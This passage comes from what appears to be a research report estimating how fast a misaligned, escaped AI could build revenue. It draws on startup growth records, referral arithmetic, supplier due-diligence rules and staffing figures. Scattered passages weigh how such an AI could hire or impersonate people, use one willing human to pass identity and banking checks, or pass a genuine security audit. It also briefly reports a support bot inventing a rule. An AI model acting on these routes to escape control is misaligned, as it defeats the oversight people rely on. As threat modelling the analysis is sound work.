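Even the smallest of these companies had doubled more than half as many times as Cursor. That suggests the market accounts for 50% to 70% of Cursor's growth, measured in doublings. The difference between the companies looks much larger in dollars, because each doubling adds more money than the last.

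Cursor's advantage looks larger than it was because it launched well before Bolt and Lovable. It also sold mainly to professional programmers, whereas Lovable and Bolt let people build software without knowing how to program. Among the other three, Lovable was the furthest behind in March but reached $100 million in July, so an early lead evidently didn't decide which of them would set a record.

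The larger problem is that these four companies had all done well. The comparison leaves out companies that entered the market and failed, so it makes the market look more helpful than it was. A year after launch, the median consumer startup in Moore and Andrusko's sample had doubled about twice from $1 million, compared with 7.6 times for Lovable. By that measure, the AI boom in general explains only about a quarter of Lovable's growth, and the rest came from its particular market or from Lovable itself.

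Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than eightfold, while OpenAI's roughly doubled, judging by the leaked figures. OpenAI sold coding agents too, so a general rise in demand for AI can't explain most of the difference.

However, OpenAI's total revenue is a poor guide to how fast its coding business grew. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT subscriptions made up about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and these were probably growing more slowly. OpenAI also caught up quickly once its coding agent, Codex, improved. Daily use of Codex rose tenfold from early August to October 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and the two companies' revenue grew at about the same rate in the third quarter.

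Most other AI developers grew far less. You and Bye note that all the other dedicated developers, including Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies, had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. They had the same general technology and could sell to many of the same customers, but they didn't have the best models. So a new market can make record growth possible even if an average competitor in it grows much less.

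### Depending on another company's models

A startup can benefit from a platform shift without developing the technology itself, but its supplier can raise prices, stop selling to it or compete with it. Cursor faced all three risks. Tunguz says success in AI coding requires computing power, models and access to customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three, but Cursor was strong only in access to customers.

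SpaceX, which had already taken over the AI developer xAI, finished buying Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It also refused to supply any new models, including Astra. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them before.

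OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do this. IDC (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative for coding with OpenAI's models.

Losing OpenAI's models would have done Cursor little immediate damage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of user traffic (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Customers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts. Even a 5% drop in revenue would have equaled only about a week's growth at Cursor's pace in early 2026. Losing Claude would have been much worse, since it handled a large share of Cursor's use, but Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*).

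OpenAI never cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI didn't explain the reversal. Clubic mentions speculation that it wanted the revenue before going public.

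Cursor was in an unusually strong position because it had several suppliers, a rich owner and enough customers that OpenAI had something to lose. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that Cursor had also helped to train Grok 4.5, one of its owner's models. A small startup that relied on one supplier would have had 76 days to replace it, little more than the time the record companies took to double.

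Even a friendly supplier can disrupt a product by retiring the model behind it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini in December 2026. Its recommended replacement costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A cheaper model is available, but a company would have to check that it was good enough.

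If a misaligned AI bought access to someone else's model, the supplier could close its account as soon as it discovered who the customer was. An AI that ran on a copy of its own weights would avoid this problem.

### Could an AI choose its moment?

An AI couldn't control when a pandemic happens or when a rival releases a better model. It might cause a crisis deliberately, but it would still need something to sell to profit from it. The record-setting companies appear to grow faster than they would at a typical time, because growth is usually measured only from when customers are ready to buy.

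Four major openings for AI products to grow quickly were the launches of Midjourney in July 2022, ChatGPT in November 2022, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. An AI that started at a random time between the first and the last would have waited roughly eight months on average for the next one. The choice of events is debatable, and eight months is probably too long, because an opening can last for months. Manus launched nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still grew at record speed. The 2017 crypto boom gave other young companies a similar opening.

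An AI might also notice and act on an opportunity sooner than people do, although direct evidence is lacking. Lovable launched about five months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and reached $100 million eight months after that. An AI that tested the new model on release day and finished a product within a week could have saved most of those five months. That head start wouldn't shorten the eight months from first sale to $100 million, except perhaps by giving the AI a period with no competitors. A ceiling measured from the first sale therefore already allows for an AI that spots opportunities instantly.

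An escaped AI could itself be the new technology, so it wouldn't have to wait for a platform shift. If it escaped before anyone sold a model as capable, it could offer work that customers couldn't buy elsewhere, much as Anthropic did after Opus 4.5. The advantage would last only until its developer or a rival released a similar model, but at the pace of the record-setting companies, a few months could be enough to reach $100 million in annual revenue.

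## How did the companies find customers so quickly?

Some of the record companies, such as Cursor, sold a cheap product that people could try and buy without talking to a salesperson. Others, such as Wiz, sold large contracts to buyers who already knew the company or its founders. An AI acting alone could copy Cursor's approach more easily, because people need much less trust in a seller to try something free than to sign a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

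### How product-led growth works

Product-led growth is growth in which people find, try and buy a product themselves. For example, a programmer might hear about the code editor Cursor online and download the free version. Within a few minutes it has written working code, so she shows it to a colleague. When her free use runs out, she pays $20 for a month by card. A few months later, a dozen people on her team are paying separately, and their employer signs one contract that covers the whole company.

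A quick first result matters most, since people who get nothing useful from a trial won't pay or recommend the product. Cursor's makers built it on the code of VS Code, an editor that Asplund says already had 28% of the market, so many programmers had little new to learn.

The file-storage company Dropbox grew this way before the AI boom and published figures for several of the steps. When it filed to sell shares in 2018, it had 500 million registered users, about 2% of whom (11 million) were paying (Fortune, 2018). Over 90% of its revenue came from people who subscribed through its app or website. In 2017, over 40% of its new business teams included someone who had already paid for an individual plan. Nearly all of the largest deals its salespeople pursued had begun as smaller purchases that the customer's employees made for themselves.

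Stratechery's *The Dropbox Comp* contrasts this with Dropbox's rival Box, whose ideal customer was a company where the chief information officer chose for everyone. One such decision can bring in thousands of users, but a salesperson has to persuade the officer first.

Lovable's users were more willing to pay than Dropbox's. GetLatka's *How Lovable Hit $100 Million Revenue in 8 Months* quotes Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, as saying that less than three months after launch, 30,000 of its 300,000 monthly users were paying. That is 10%, compared with 2% for Dropbox, though Dropbox's figure would be higher if it counted only people who had used the service that month.

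### The arithmetic of referral

Marketers measure how well a product spreads with k, the average number of new users each user brings in. *Gamification, virality and retention in educational online platform* (2014) calculates k by multiplying the number of invitations each user sends by the share of people who accept. If each user sends five invitations and 20% of people accept, k is 1.

Suppose N people start using a product without an invitation, and each user brings in k others on average. The first N bring in kN people, who bring in k²N more, and so on. If k is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total approaches N/(1 − k). With k = 0.6, 1,000 initial users lead to a total of 2,500.

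If k is above 1, each round brings in k times as many new users as the one before, and growth continues until there are no new people to reach. The speed depends on how long a round takes. With k = 1.2, the number of new users doubles about every four rounds, which takes 11 or 12 days if a round lasts three days and nearly four months if it lasts a month.

In real campaigns, k can be well below 1. Iribarren and Moro (2011), in *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks*, tracked a promotion in eleven European markets that offered people a chance to win a laptop for recommending a newsletter by email. About 8% of the people who received a recommendation passed it on, each to an average of three others, so k was about 0.25. It ranged from 0.15 in France to 0.40 in Spain.

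The people who started the chains sent 2.51 recommendations each on average. The formula predicts that an average chain reaches 1 + 2.51/(1 − 0.246) = 4.33 people, and the actual average was 4.34. The k for new subscribers was presumably even lower, because some recipients won't have subscribed.

Dropbox did better, growing from 4 million to 25 million users in about 15 months without spending anything on advertising (Mangalindan 2011, *Dropbox*). About 30% of new users came through a scheme that gave people extra storage for each successful referral, and another 20% through its file-sharing features. If people brought in others soon after joining, k was about 0.5. But Dropbox was doubling about every six months. If people typically took six months to bring in someone else, those who brought in half of each month's new users had joined when Dropbox was adding only half as many users a month,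 so k was about 1.

The Chinese shopping site Beidian must have had a k above 1. Apart from a few initial users, people could join only if a member invited them, yet 11.9 million joined in about ten months. *When Your Friends Become Sellers* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that Beidian gave members a bonus for each person they brought in. Members could also pay about $60 to become sellers, who earned a commission when their friends bought something. Many members did not become customers quickly, if at all, since only about 3 million people bought anything in the following six months.

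A k below 1 gives a company more users but doesn't raise its percentage growth rate. With k = 0.5, a company has twice as many users at every date as it would have without referrals. It reaches both $1 million and $100 million in revenue one doubling time sooner, but the time between them stays the same. To grow a hundredfold in a year, Cursor needed either a k above 1 or a growing flow of new users from other sources.

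Cursor's revenue grew by about 47% a month in 2024. If all of that growth came from word of mouth and no customers left, each customer had to persuade another person to pay roughly every two months. That seems plausible for programmers who work in teams, but Cursor hasn't published a measurement of it.

Outside events probably helped too. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) found that friends on a social network influenced one another to take up an online service, but outside triggers seemed to be needed for it to spread across the whole network. For Cursor, those triggers could have included news coverage, posts by well-known programmers and the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

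### Few large customers or many small ones

Sacra's *Cursor's Developer-Led Rapid Growth* estimates how many customers four software companies had when they reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue. One of them, Ramp, provides company payment cards and expense software.

| Company | Customers | Average paid per year | Time from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 360,000 | $276 | About 12 months |
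| Ramp | 5,000 | $20,000 | 24 months |
| Deel | 1,800 | $55,000 | 20 months |
| Wiz | 260 | $384,000 | 18 months |

On the way to $100 million, Cursor gained nearly 30,000 paying customers a month on average, while Wiz gained about 14. One Wiz contract brought in as much revenue as 1,400 Cursor subscriptions. Cursor still had plenty of room to grow, since Asplund estimates its share of the world's programmers at only 1.3%. Its number of paying users doubled to about 720,000 over the next three months.

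Sacra says Cursor grew quickly because it sold a cheap product in an enormous market, to customers who could buy it without waiting for their employer's approval. This is probably right for Cursor, but smaller sales don't always lead to faster growth. Among the other three companies, those with larger contracts grew faster.

Arena is a stronger counterexample. It reached $100 million eight months after it began selling, and Sacra infers from that pace that most of the money came from a few AI developers and other large companies. Large contracts can apparently produce record growth if the buyers are ready to sign.

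Wiz had to spend heavily to win its contracts. Sacra's *Israel's YC of cybersecurity* describes a plan to raise $900 million and hire 750 people to sign up large companies before older security firms had competing products. The bank Morgan Stanley and the luxury goods group LVMH became customers. An AI acting alone would struggle to copy this strategy.

Anthropic grew mostly by selling more to customers it already had. Its total revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. The Indian Express reports a ninefold rise in existing customers' spending. If that figure covers all existing customers, they supplied roughly 70% of the growth.

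Growth from existing customers can be very fast because the seller doesn't have to find new ones. A customer who pays for each use can spend ten times as much next month without signing anything. But to spend that much, the customer needs a lot of work for the product to do. Anthropic's customers are unusually large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year.

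### What existed before the clock started

Lovable reached $1 million in ARR eight days after its launch in November 2024, according to Sacra's *Lovable vs Bolt.new vs Cursor*. Its eight-month record is therefore about the same whether counted from launch or from the first $1 million in ARR.

But programmers had known about its predecessor for 17 months. In June 2023 Osika released GPT Engineer, a free program that wrote software from a description. Anyone could read and change its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Within two months, 40,000 people had starred it, GitHub's version of bookmarking. Lovable (2025) credits its growth to this community and to posts and videos on X, TikTok and YouTube.

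The community alone didn't produce fast growth. Osika and his co-founder had already launched a paid version in late 2023. Contrary Research reports that this version reached the front pages of Product Hunt and Hacker News, two sites where programmers look for new products, and drew hundreds of paying users overnight. At Lovable's later starting price of $20 a month, 500 users would bring in only $120,000 a year. Sales didn't grow quickly until the relaunch a year later. Since the audience already existed, improvements in the product and the models behind it probably explain the change.

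Bolt's success is further evidence that Lovable's initial following doesn't explain most of its growth to $100 million. Sacra's *Open Source Fueled Lovable's Growth* says that Lovable started with a following, whereas Bolt caught on because people could use it instantly in a web browser. In March 2025 Bolt had more than twice Lovable's ARR. The following may have saved Lovable a few weeks in finding its first customers.

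Arena depended much more on what came before it started charging. Two doctoral students at Berkeley, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, started it in 2023 as a side project. According to Contrary Research, they worked with Ion Stoica, a professor who had already co-founded several companies. By April 2025, AI developers had used the site for more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to Sacra's *Revenue Tied to Lab Testing Cycles*. Arena started charging five months later, so some of its first customers were probably companies that already relied on it.

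Arena's free users were also part of its product, because AI developers pay to learn which answers those users prefer. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts the number of users at 5 million. An AI could write similar software in days, but it would have no users to vote on the answers. Arena's rival Yupp failed even with investors' money. So eight months is a poor guide to how quickly an AI with no users could build the same business.

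Wiz's founders relied on their track record rather than an existing audience. CTech reports that the four of them had started the security company Adallom in 2012 and sold it to Microsoft for $320 million in 2015. They then ran Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel, and Assaf Rappaport, now Wiz's chief executive, also led its cloud security group, according to his biography in *Wiz’s First 6 Months as Part of Google*. So they had spent years working on the problem that Wiz would solve, probably with some of the same customers.

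The seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, where several of them helped develop GPT-3. Their record presumably helped them raise about $700 million before they had a product. They were already well known in the industry by 2023, but Anthropic earned only $41 million that year, so their record seems to have done less to attract customers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on coding with bringing in business customers.

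### How much of this needs a known person?

The clearest evidence that a founder's reputation matters comes from investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia had backed Adallom, and its *Wiz and Google* says that it funded Wiz before the founders had a product or knew exactly what they would build. Sequoia probably would not have done that for founders it didn't know. A buyer's reputation may also matter to founders who are selling their company. When Wiz bought the startup Gem Security, Gem's co-founder Arie Zilberstein told Fortune (2024) that Rappaport's experience of selling a company had "helped one hundred percent" because it built trust.

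Neither case shows that customers cared who the founders were. Large customers want reassurance, but they can get some of it without relying on the founders' reputations. Ustinov (2026), in *Reaching $100M in Revenue As AI Sales-Led B2B*, looked at how 17 of the fastest-growing AI companies sold to businesses. Fifteen had started with a single narrow use, and about three-quarters demonstrated their products on real cases or the buyer's own data. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, came to meetings at law firms with an analysis of cases the firm had already handled. Some companies charged only for results. Sierra, a customer service company, started by charging about $1 for each request its software resolved, when human staff might have cost $7 to $10.

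An AI could do all of this without a famous founder. Other methods on Ustinov's list would be harder for an AI. Companies often sent lawyers to sell to lawyers and doctors to sell to doctors, and used a well-known first client to win the next. An AI would have to hire or impersonate such people, and it would still need that first client. Ustinov runs a marketing software company and studied only successful firms. Unsuccessful firms may have used the same methods.

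A cheap product seems to need a well-known person much less. Cursor's founders were recent graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and few programmers had heard of them, but hundreds of thousands of people still gave Cursor their card details.

People will even recommend a product without knowing who made it. Arena's visitors choose an answer before they know which company's model wrote it. In August 2025 an image editor called "nano-banana" became popular on the site before Google confirmed that it was the developer. This is only weak evidence about paying customers, because the editor was free, people already trusted Arena, and many guessed that Google had made it. Bitcoin is better evidence that people will risk money, since its inventor is still unknown.

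Beidian's customers relied on friends and relatives, not on the founders. About 96% of the members who invited anyone brought in fewer than 100 people, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the site grew through ordinary people rather than celebrities. An AI could likewise pay people to recommend its product to their friends, who wouldn't need to know who ran the company.

A cautious upper bound therefore shouldn't assume slower growth just because an AI would have no famous founder. Having no existing audience is a more serious handicap, but an AI could try to build one as Osika did, by giving away a useful tool. Programmers often use free code from people they know only by a username, so GPT Engineer might have received nearly as many stars if its author had been an AI with an invented name.

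## What must a new supplier prove before a large company buys from it?

Before buying from a new supplier, a large company normally wants evidence that the supplier is a registered business, that it will handle data safely, and that a named person can answer for it. These checks, called vendor due diligence, take from a week to more than a year. An AI could probably pass most of them if it had a registered company and a person willing to answer for it, but with neither it could hardly sell to large companies at all.

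### From first interest to first payment

Suppose a lending team at a bank tries a new tool that summarises loan applications, and wants to buy it for $300,000 a year. The supplier is a startup with ten employees. Before the bank pays, its legal, security and purchasing staff might ask for the following:

| Check | What the supplier provides | What has to exist behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and ownership | Company number and names of the main owners | A legal entity with identifiable owners |
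| Security questionnaire | Answers about encryption, backups and who can see the data | Knowledge of its own systems |
| Independent audit | A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate | An outside auditor and records to audit |
| Data protection | Contract terms on storing, using and deleting personal data | An entity the bank can sue |
| Insurance | A certificate of cover for data breaches and mistakes | An insurer that accepts the supplier |
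| Financial health | Accounts or proof of funding | Enough money to stay in business |
| Signature | A signed contract | A person with authority to sign |
| Supplier registration | Tax number and payment details | A bank account in the company's name |

The supplier then sends an invoice, which large companies often take another 30 to 60 days to pay.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The simpler Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether the protections worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body visits the company to check that it complies.

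WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* puts the normal time to get a SOC 2 report at six to twelve months. An AI could write the policies and collect the evidence in a day, but it couldn't shorten the period that a Type 2 report must cover. But a supplier can show the same report to every customer, so the wait mainly delays its first few large sales. The supplier can sell to smaller customers in the meantime.

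### How long the checks take

Surveys of buyers differ widely on how long it takes to vet a new supplier. According to GAN Integrity's *The State of Third Party Due Diligence*, 71% of organisations finish their initial checks within two weeks. In KPMG's *Global TPRM survey 2026 Report* (2026), about four in five of the 165 respondents at financial companies said they bring a chosen supplier on board within 60 days. But ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,465 people who work on these checks, and 60% said a single assessment takes at least four months. All three organisations sell software or services for managing suppliers.

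The surveys probably disagree because they measure different things. ProcessUnity's figure seems to include routine reviews of existing suppliers, who have little reason to hurry. On average, 27% of suppliers never reply to the questionnaire, and most survey respondents wait at least four months for an answer. A startup hoping for a $300,000 contract would reply much sooner. Fixing the problems that a review finds takes six days on average, according to Ponemon-Sullivan Privacy Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, which summarises the same survey.

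KPMG's figure of one or two months is therefore a better estimate for a new supplier that wants the sale, though it leaves out the time the buyer spends choosing. An AI could answer a questionnaire within minutes, but it would still have to wait for the buyer's staff. In ProcessUnity's survey, 63% of respondents said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours of work, and 40% had a backlog.

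Buyers can bring a supplier on board quickly when they want to. In KPMG's survey, 60% of financial companies do so within 30 days for their most critical suppliers, and 39% do so for moderately important ones. The most critical suppliers can do the most damage, but KPMG says that companies deal with them first.

### The rules for banks and other financial companies

Banks check suppliers partly because regulators expect it. In 2023 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance for US banks. Under the guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier and should check more closely when the work is riskier. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but examiners use it when they inspect banks.

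The guidance suggests that a bank find out who ultimately owns the supplier, whether the owners are under US sanctions, and whether the supplier has the licences it needs. It also suggests looking at the qualifications of the people in charge, background checks on staff, and plans for replacing key people. A supplier with no people could not answer several of these questions satisfactorily.

Banks are still meant to check suppliers with good reputations, since the guidance says that past experience with a supplier is not enough on its own. But the guidance doesn't exclude new companies. If a supplier is too new to provide the usual information, the bank can look for other evidence, monitor the supplier more closely or choose a different one.

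In practice, the checks are hardest on small suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) draws on a meeting of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. It reports that large AI and cloud companies often refuse to give banks information they ask for, and that banks have no alternative suppliers. New suppliers often struggle because they don't know what a bank has to ask. The association represents banks, which want regulators to stop criticising them for missing information, so it has a reason to stress how little they can get. An AI acting alone would lack a large developer's bargaining power, but it would probably know the guidance better than most startups.

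The European Union's stricter rules, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), have applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. These companies have to assess a technology supplier before signing, keep a register of all such contracts, and include certain terms, such as the right to end the contract. If the supplier supports a critical function, the contract must also let the buyer and its regulators inspect the supplier, and the buyer needs a plan for ending its use of the supplier. Some people at the association's meeting thought DORA went too far, particularly on a supplier's subcontractors. An AI that rented its computers would have at least one subcontractor for the buyer to ask about.

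These rules cover only the financial sector. Companies in other industries have more freedom over what they ask of suppliers, although European data-protection law requires them to have a contract with any supplier that handles personal data for them.

### Identity checks on every business

A company that sells $20 subscriptions may never receive a security questionnaire, but it still needs a way to take payments. Banks and payment processors have to know whose money they are handling, mainly because of laws against money laundering.

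When a company opens its first account at a US bank, the bank generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. The bank then verifies their identities, for example with a passport. European rules are similar. A payment processor, which handles card payments for online sellers, typically asks for the business's legal name, tax number, bank account and the identity of a person who represents it. A person trading without a company goes through much the same process.

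These checks are usually fast, and a processor may approve an ordinary business on the same day. Even after approval, the processor can ask for more documents as sales grow, and it can hold back money if the answers don't satisfy it, because it may have to cover refunds if a seller disappears. It would probably look again at a new seller whose revenue grew a hundredfold in a year.

Identity checks cost the record companies almost no time, because their founders had passports and could register a company. The growth records therefore say nothing about how much slower a company would grow if nobody could pass these checks on its behalf. (Some companies have grown quickly without the licences they needed, but even they had people behind them.)

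### How much revenue depends on large buyers

Large companies became important to Cursor only after it had set its growth record. They supplied about 60% of its revenue when its run rate passed $2 billion in early 2026. Sacra repeats this figure, which TechBriefly's *Cursor revenue run rate reaches 2 billion milestone* (2026) traces to Bloomberg's reporting. The other 40%, about $800 million a year, came from individuals and smaller businesses, which presumably required little proof from a supplier. A company can evidently bring in several times $100 million a year without relying on large buyers.

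Cursor reached those buyers through programmers who already used it. According to Silicon Canals, it could then sell their employers security features and central administration. So by the time an employer formally reviewed the product, it already knew that its staff wanted it.

This doesn't always work. Sacra notes that many large companies block new programming tools for security reasons and use GitHub's, which they have already approved. Cursor responded by adding features such as a log of what its users do. In February 2026 it hired an experienced sales executive to win more large customers.

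Anthropic depends on businesses more than Cursor does. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses, though that probably includes small firms that pay by card.

Large accounts brought in at least 38% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, by a rough estimate from its prospectus. Financial Express reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million that year, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and more than 11,900 at least $100,000. The five largest brought in $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of revenue for that period. If the rest of these customers each spent only the minimum for their group, the total was $13.4 billion. The true share must be higher, since most of them will have spent more than the minimum.

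A new supplier can also sell to large companies through the cloud companies' online marketplaces. The buyer already has a contract with the cloud company, so it can often skip registering a new supplier and negotiating from scratch, though it may still review the product's security.

Anthropic made most of its early sales without cloud companies, but their share of its revenue reached 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Cloud companies therefore seem to have helped Anthropic grow once it was selling to large companies.

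Selling through a cloud marketplace still requires a legal identity, because the cloud company checks the seller. One approval can give a supplier access to thousands of buyers, but the cloud company can end all of that access at once by removing the product.

### How firm are the checks?

Companies don't check every supplier. ProcessUnity's respondents assess 36% of theirs on average, partly because a check can cost too much to be worthwhile for a small purchase. A check that takes 40 hours of staff time at $75 an hour costs $3,000, which is more than a year of Cursor's $40-a-month business plan for six people.

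Most suppliers also don't go through the most thorough checks. In GAN Integrity's survey, only about 35% of suppliers and other business partners underwent enhanced due diligence. Ncontracts' *State of Third Party Risk Management 2026* (2026) found that 43% of organisations class no more than 5% of their suppliers as critical.

The buyer may go ahead even when a review finds problems. Only 16% of ProcessUnity's respondents said that suppliers complete at least 90% of the required fixes before starting work, and 18% said that suppliers complete none. Where suppliers had finished half the fixes or fewer, 46% of respondents said that the business needed the supplier immediately.

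Audit reports have come under suspicion too. The startup Delve sold software that helped companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of faking evidence and of writing conclusions that auditors then approved without proper testing (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 493 were reportedly almost identical.

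Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company blamed the similarities on standard templates. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, especially in drafts, but not the more serious accusation that conclusions were written before an auditor had tested anything. That accusation remains unproven, although Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and WeMoral reports that a class action followed.

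Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable, one of the record companies, said it was not a Delve customer, but Inc. lists it among the clients that announced they were leaving. Both could be right if Lovable had already left when it said this.

The affair has probably made buyers more careful. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* says that affected customers had to redo their certifications and that established competitors such as Vanta gained business. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could themselves be liable, which gives them a reason to check more than the certificate.

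Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that what a SOC 2 report says can differ from what happens inside the supplier. Chio runs a company that sells supplier checks, but the point holds even for honest reports. A SOC 2 audit tests whether a company limits access to data and keeps proper records, but not what it intends to do with its profits. A business run by a misaligned AI could therefore pass a genuine audit.

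### Do the checks limit revenue or only delay it?

Companies that sell mainly to large organisations have grown very fast despite these checks. Wiz set its record selling to such customers, although its product needs access to their cloud systems, which any security team would examine closely. Ustinov gives slower examples from fields that handle sensitive information. Harvey, which sells to law firms, went from almost nothing to $195 million in ARR in 36 months. Abridge, whose software writes medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients, needed about 30 months to pass $100 million from a start of $6 million, doubling roughly every seven months.

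How much a delay matters depends on how a company finds its customers. If the checks add two months to every sale but the company can approach new buyers in the meantime, all of its revenue arrives two months later. Its doubling time stays the same, and so does the time it takes to grow from $1 million to $100 million.

The delay slows growth more if each group of customers has to sign before the next will consider buying. Suppose a company doubles its customers in each round of sales, and a round takes three months without checks. Growing a hundredfold then takes about 20 months. If checks add two months to each round, the same growth takes about 33 months. An unknown supplier is more likely to face this problem, because its early customers are its main evidence that it can be trusted.

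Wiz's 18 months included the time for buyers' checks, so the checks can't have slowed it this much. But its founders were already well known to buyers and had plenty of money for salespeople.

An AI would find it much harder to provide a legal entity and a responsible person than to wait out the delay. Most of the other requirements are paperwork, which an AI could do faster than a human supplier. But somebody has to own the company, sign the contract and show identification to the bank, and that person can be sued or prosecuted if something goes wrong. An AI acting alone has no such person, so these checks would block it from nearly all sales to large companies and most ordinary card payments.

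One willing person could remove most of this obstacle. They wouldn't need to be famous or skilled, or even know that the AI was misaligned. A cautious upper bound should allow for an AI that has such a person and loses only a month or two to checks on its first large sales. If it sold cheap subscriptions instead, it might lose only a few days.

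## How few people can run a company that grows this fast?

Lovable reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with about 45 employees, and Base44, a similar company with fewer than ten, sold for $80 million after six months. An AI acting alone might therefore need to do the work of very few people. But the AI systems that have run real businesses in public trials have made small profits at best, and the two that opened a shop and a café in 2026 lost money.

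### Revenue per employee

TechCrunch put Lovable's staff at 45 in July 2025. PoweredByAI's *Lovable says it added $100M in revenue last month alone* (2026), which repeats a later TechCrunch report, gives 146 employees in February 2026, when ARR passed $400 million. The investor blog SaaStr reports that Cursor had 300 employees when it reached $1 billion. Slack's figures come from its 2019 prospectus, and those for Wiz and Anthropic come from press reports. Anthropic's headcount is the roughest number in the table.

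| Company | Date | Employees | Annual revenue or run rate | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | January 2019 | 1,500 | $400 million | $0.27 million |
| Midjourney | Late 2023 | 40 | $200 million | $5 million |
| Wiz | Spring 2024 | 900 | $350 million | $0.39 million |
| Lovable | July 2025 | 45 | $100 million | $2.2 million |
| Cursor | November 2025 | 300 | $1 billion | $3.3 million |
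| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About 2,500 | $9 billion | $3.6 million |
| Lovable | February 2026 | 146 | $400 million | $2.7 million |

Lovable brought in about as much revenue as Slack had, but with a tenth of Slack's staff. Lovable's revenue per employee also rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million in seven months. The figures in The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* imply $3.4 million, but the headcount is the same as in February, so it is probably out of date. The rise across companies hasn't been steady, since Midjourney had more revenue per employee in 2023 than Cursor did two years later.

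Part of the increase comes from growth, because companies hire more slowly than their sales rise. Lovable's ARR had been $200 million the previous November. If its 146 employees in February were what it needed to handle November's sales, it needed one employee for every $1.4 million of ARR.

The AI companies also pay much more of their revenue to suppliers. At a gross margin of 25%, the average Bessemer found for its fastest growers, Cursor would have had about $830,000 per employee left after direct costs. Slack, with a gross margin of about 87%, had about $230,000. Cursor's lead over Slack is still large on this measure, but it shrinks from twelvefold to less than fourfold.

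### The people the payroll leaves out

Headcounts leave out contractors, including those who do most of the work that Mercor sells. They also leave out the people who built what a company buys or downloads.

For Cursor, the most important of these are probably the staff of the model developers. If Cursor paid those developers half of its $1 billion, the $500 million would pay for about 140 people at Anthropic's $3.6 million of revenue per employee, raising the number behind Cursor from 300 to 440. This still leaves out the people who make the chips, run the data centres and write training data. An estimate based on payments also can't include people whose work Cursor got free, such as the Microsoft employees and volunteers who wrote VS Code.

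An AI could also pay for these people's work or download it. The payroll is therefore a better guide than the full count to how many people an AI would have to replace.

SaaStr says Cursor spent nothing on marketing on its way to $100 million, so it had little need for marketers at that stage. Someone still had to decide what to build, set prices, raise money and negotiate with model developers that were also competitors. These decisions don't take many hours, but mistakes are expensive. When Cursor misjudged its pricing change in June 2025, it had to offer refunds.

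Customer support takes many more hours, and Cursor automated some of it. In April 2025 its AI support agent told customers about a nonexistent rule against using Cursor on more than one device. Some customers cancelled before one of the founders corrected the mistake.

A growing company also has to find staff. Lovable added about 100 people in seven months, more than three a week, and interviewing and training them must have taken much of the existing employees' time. An AI that could run more copies of itself would avoid this delay if it could pay for the computing.

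### The smallest companies

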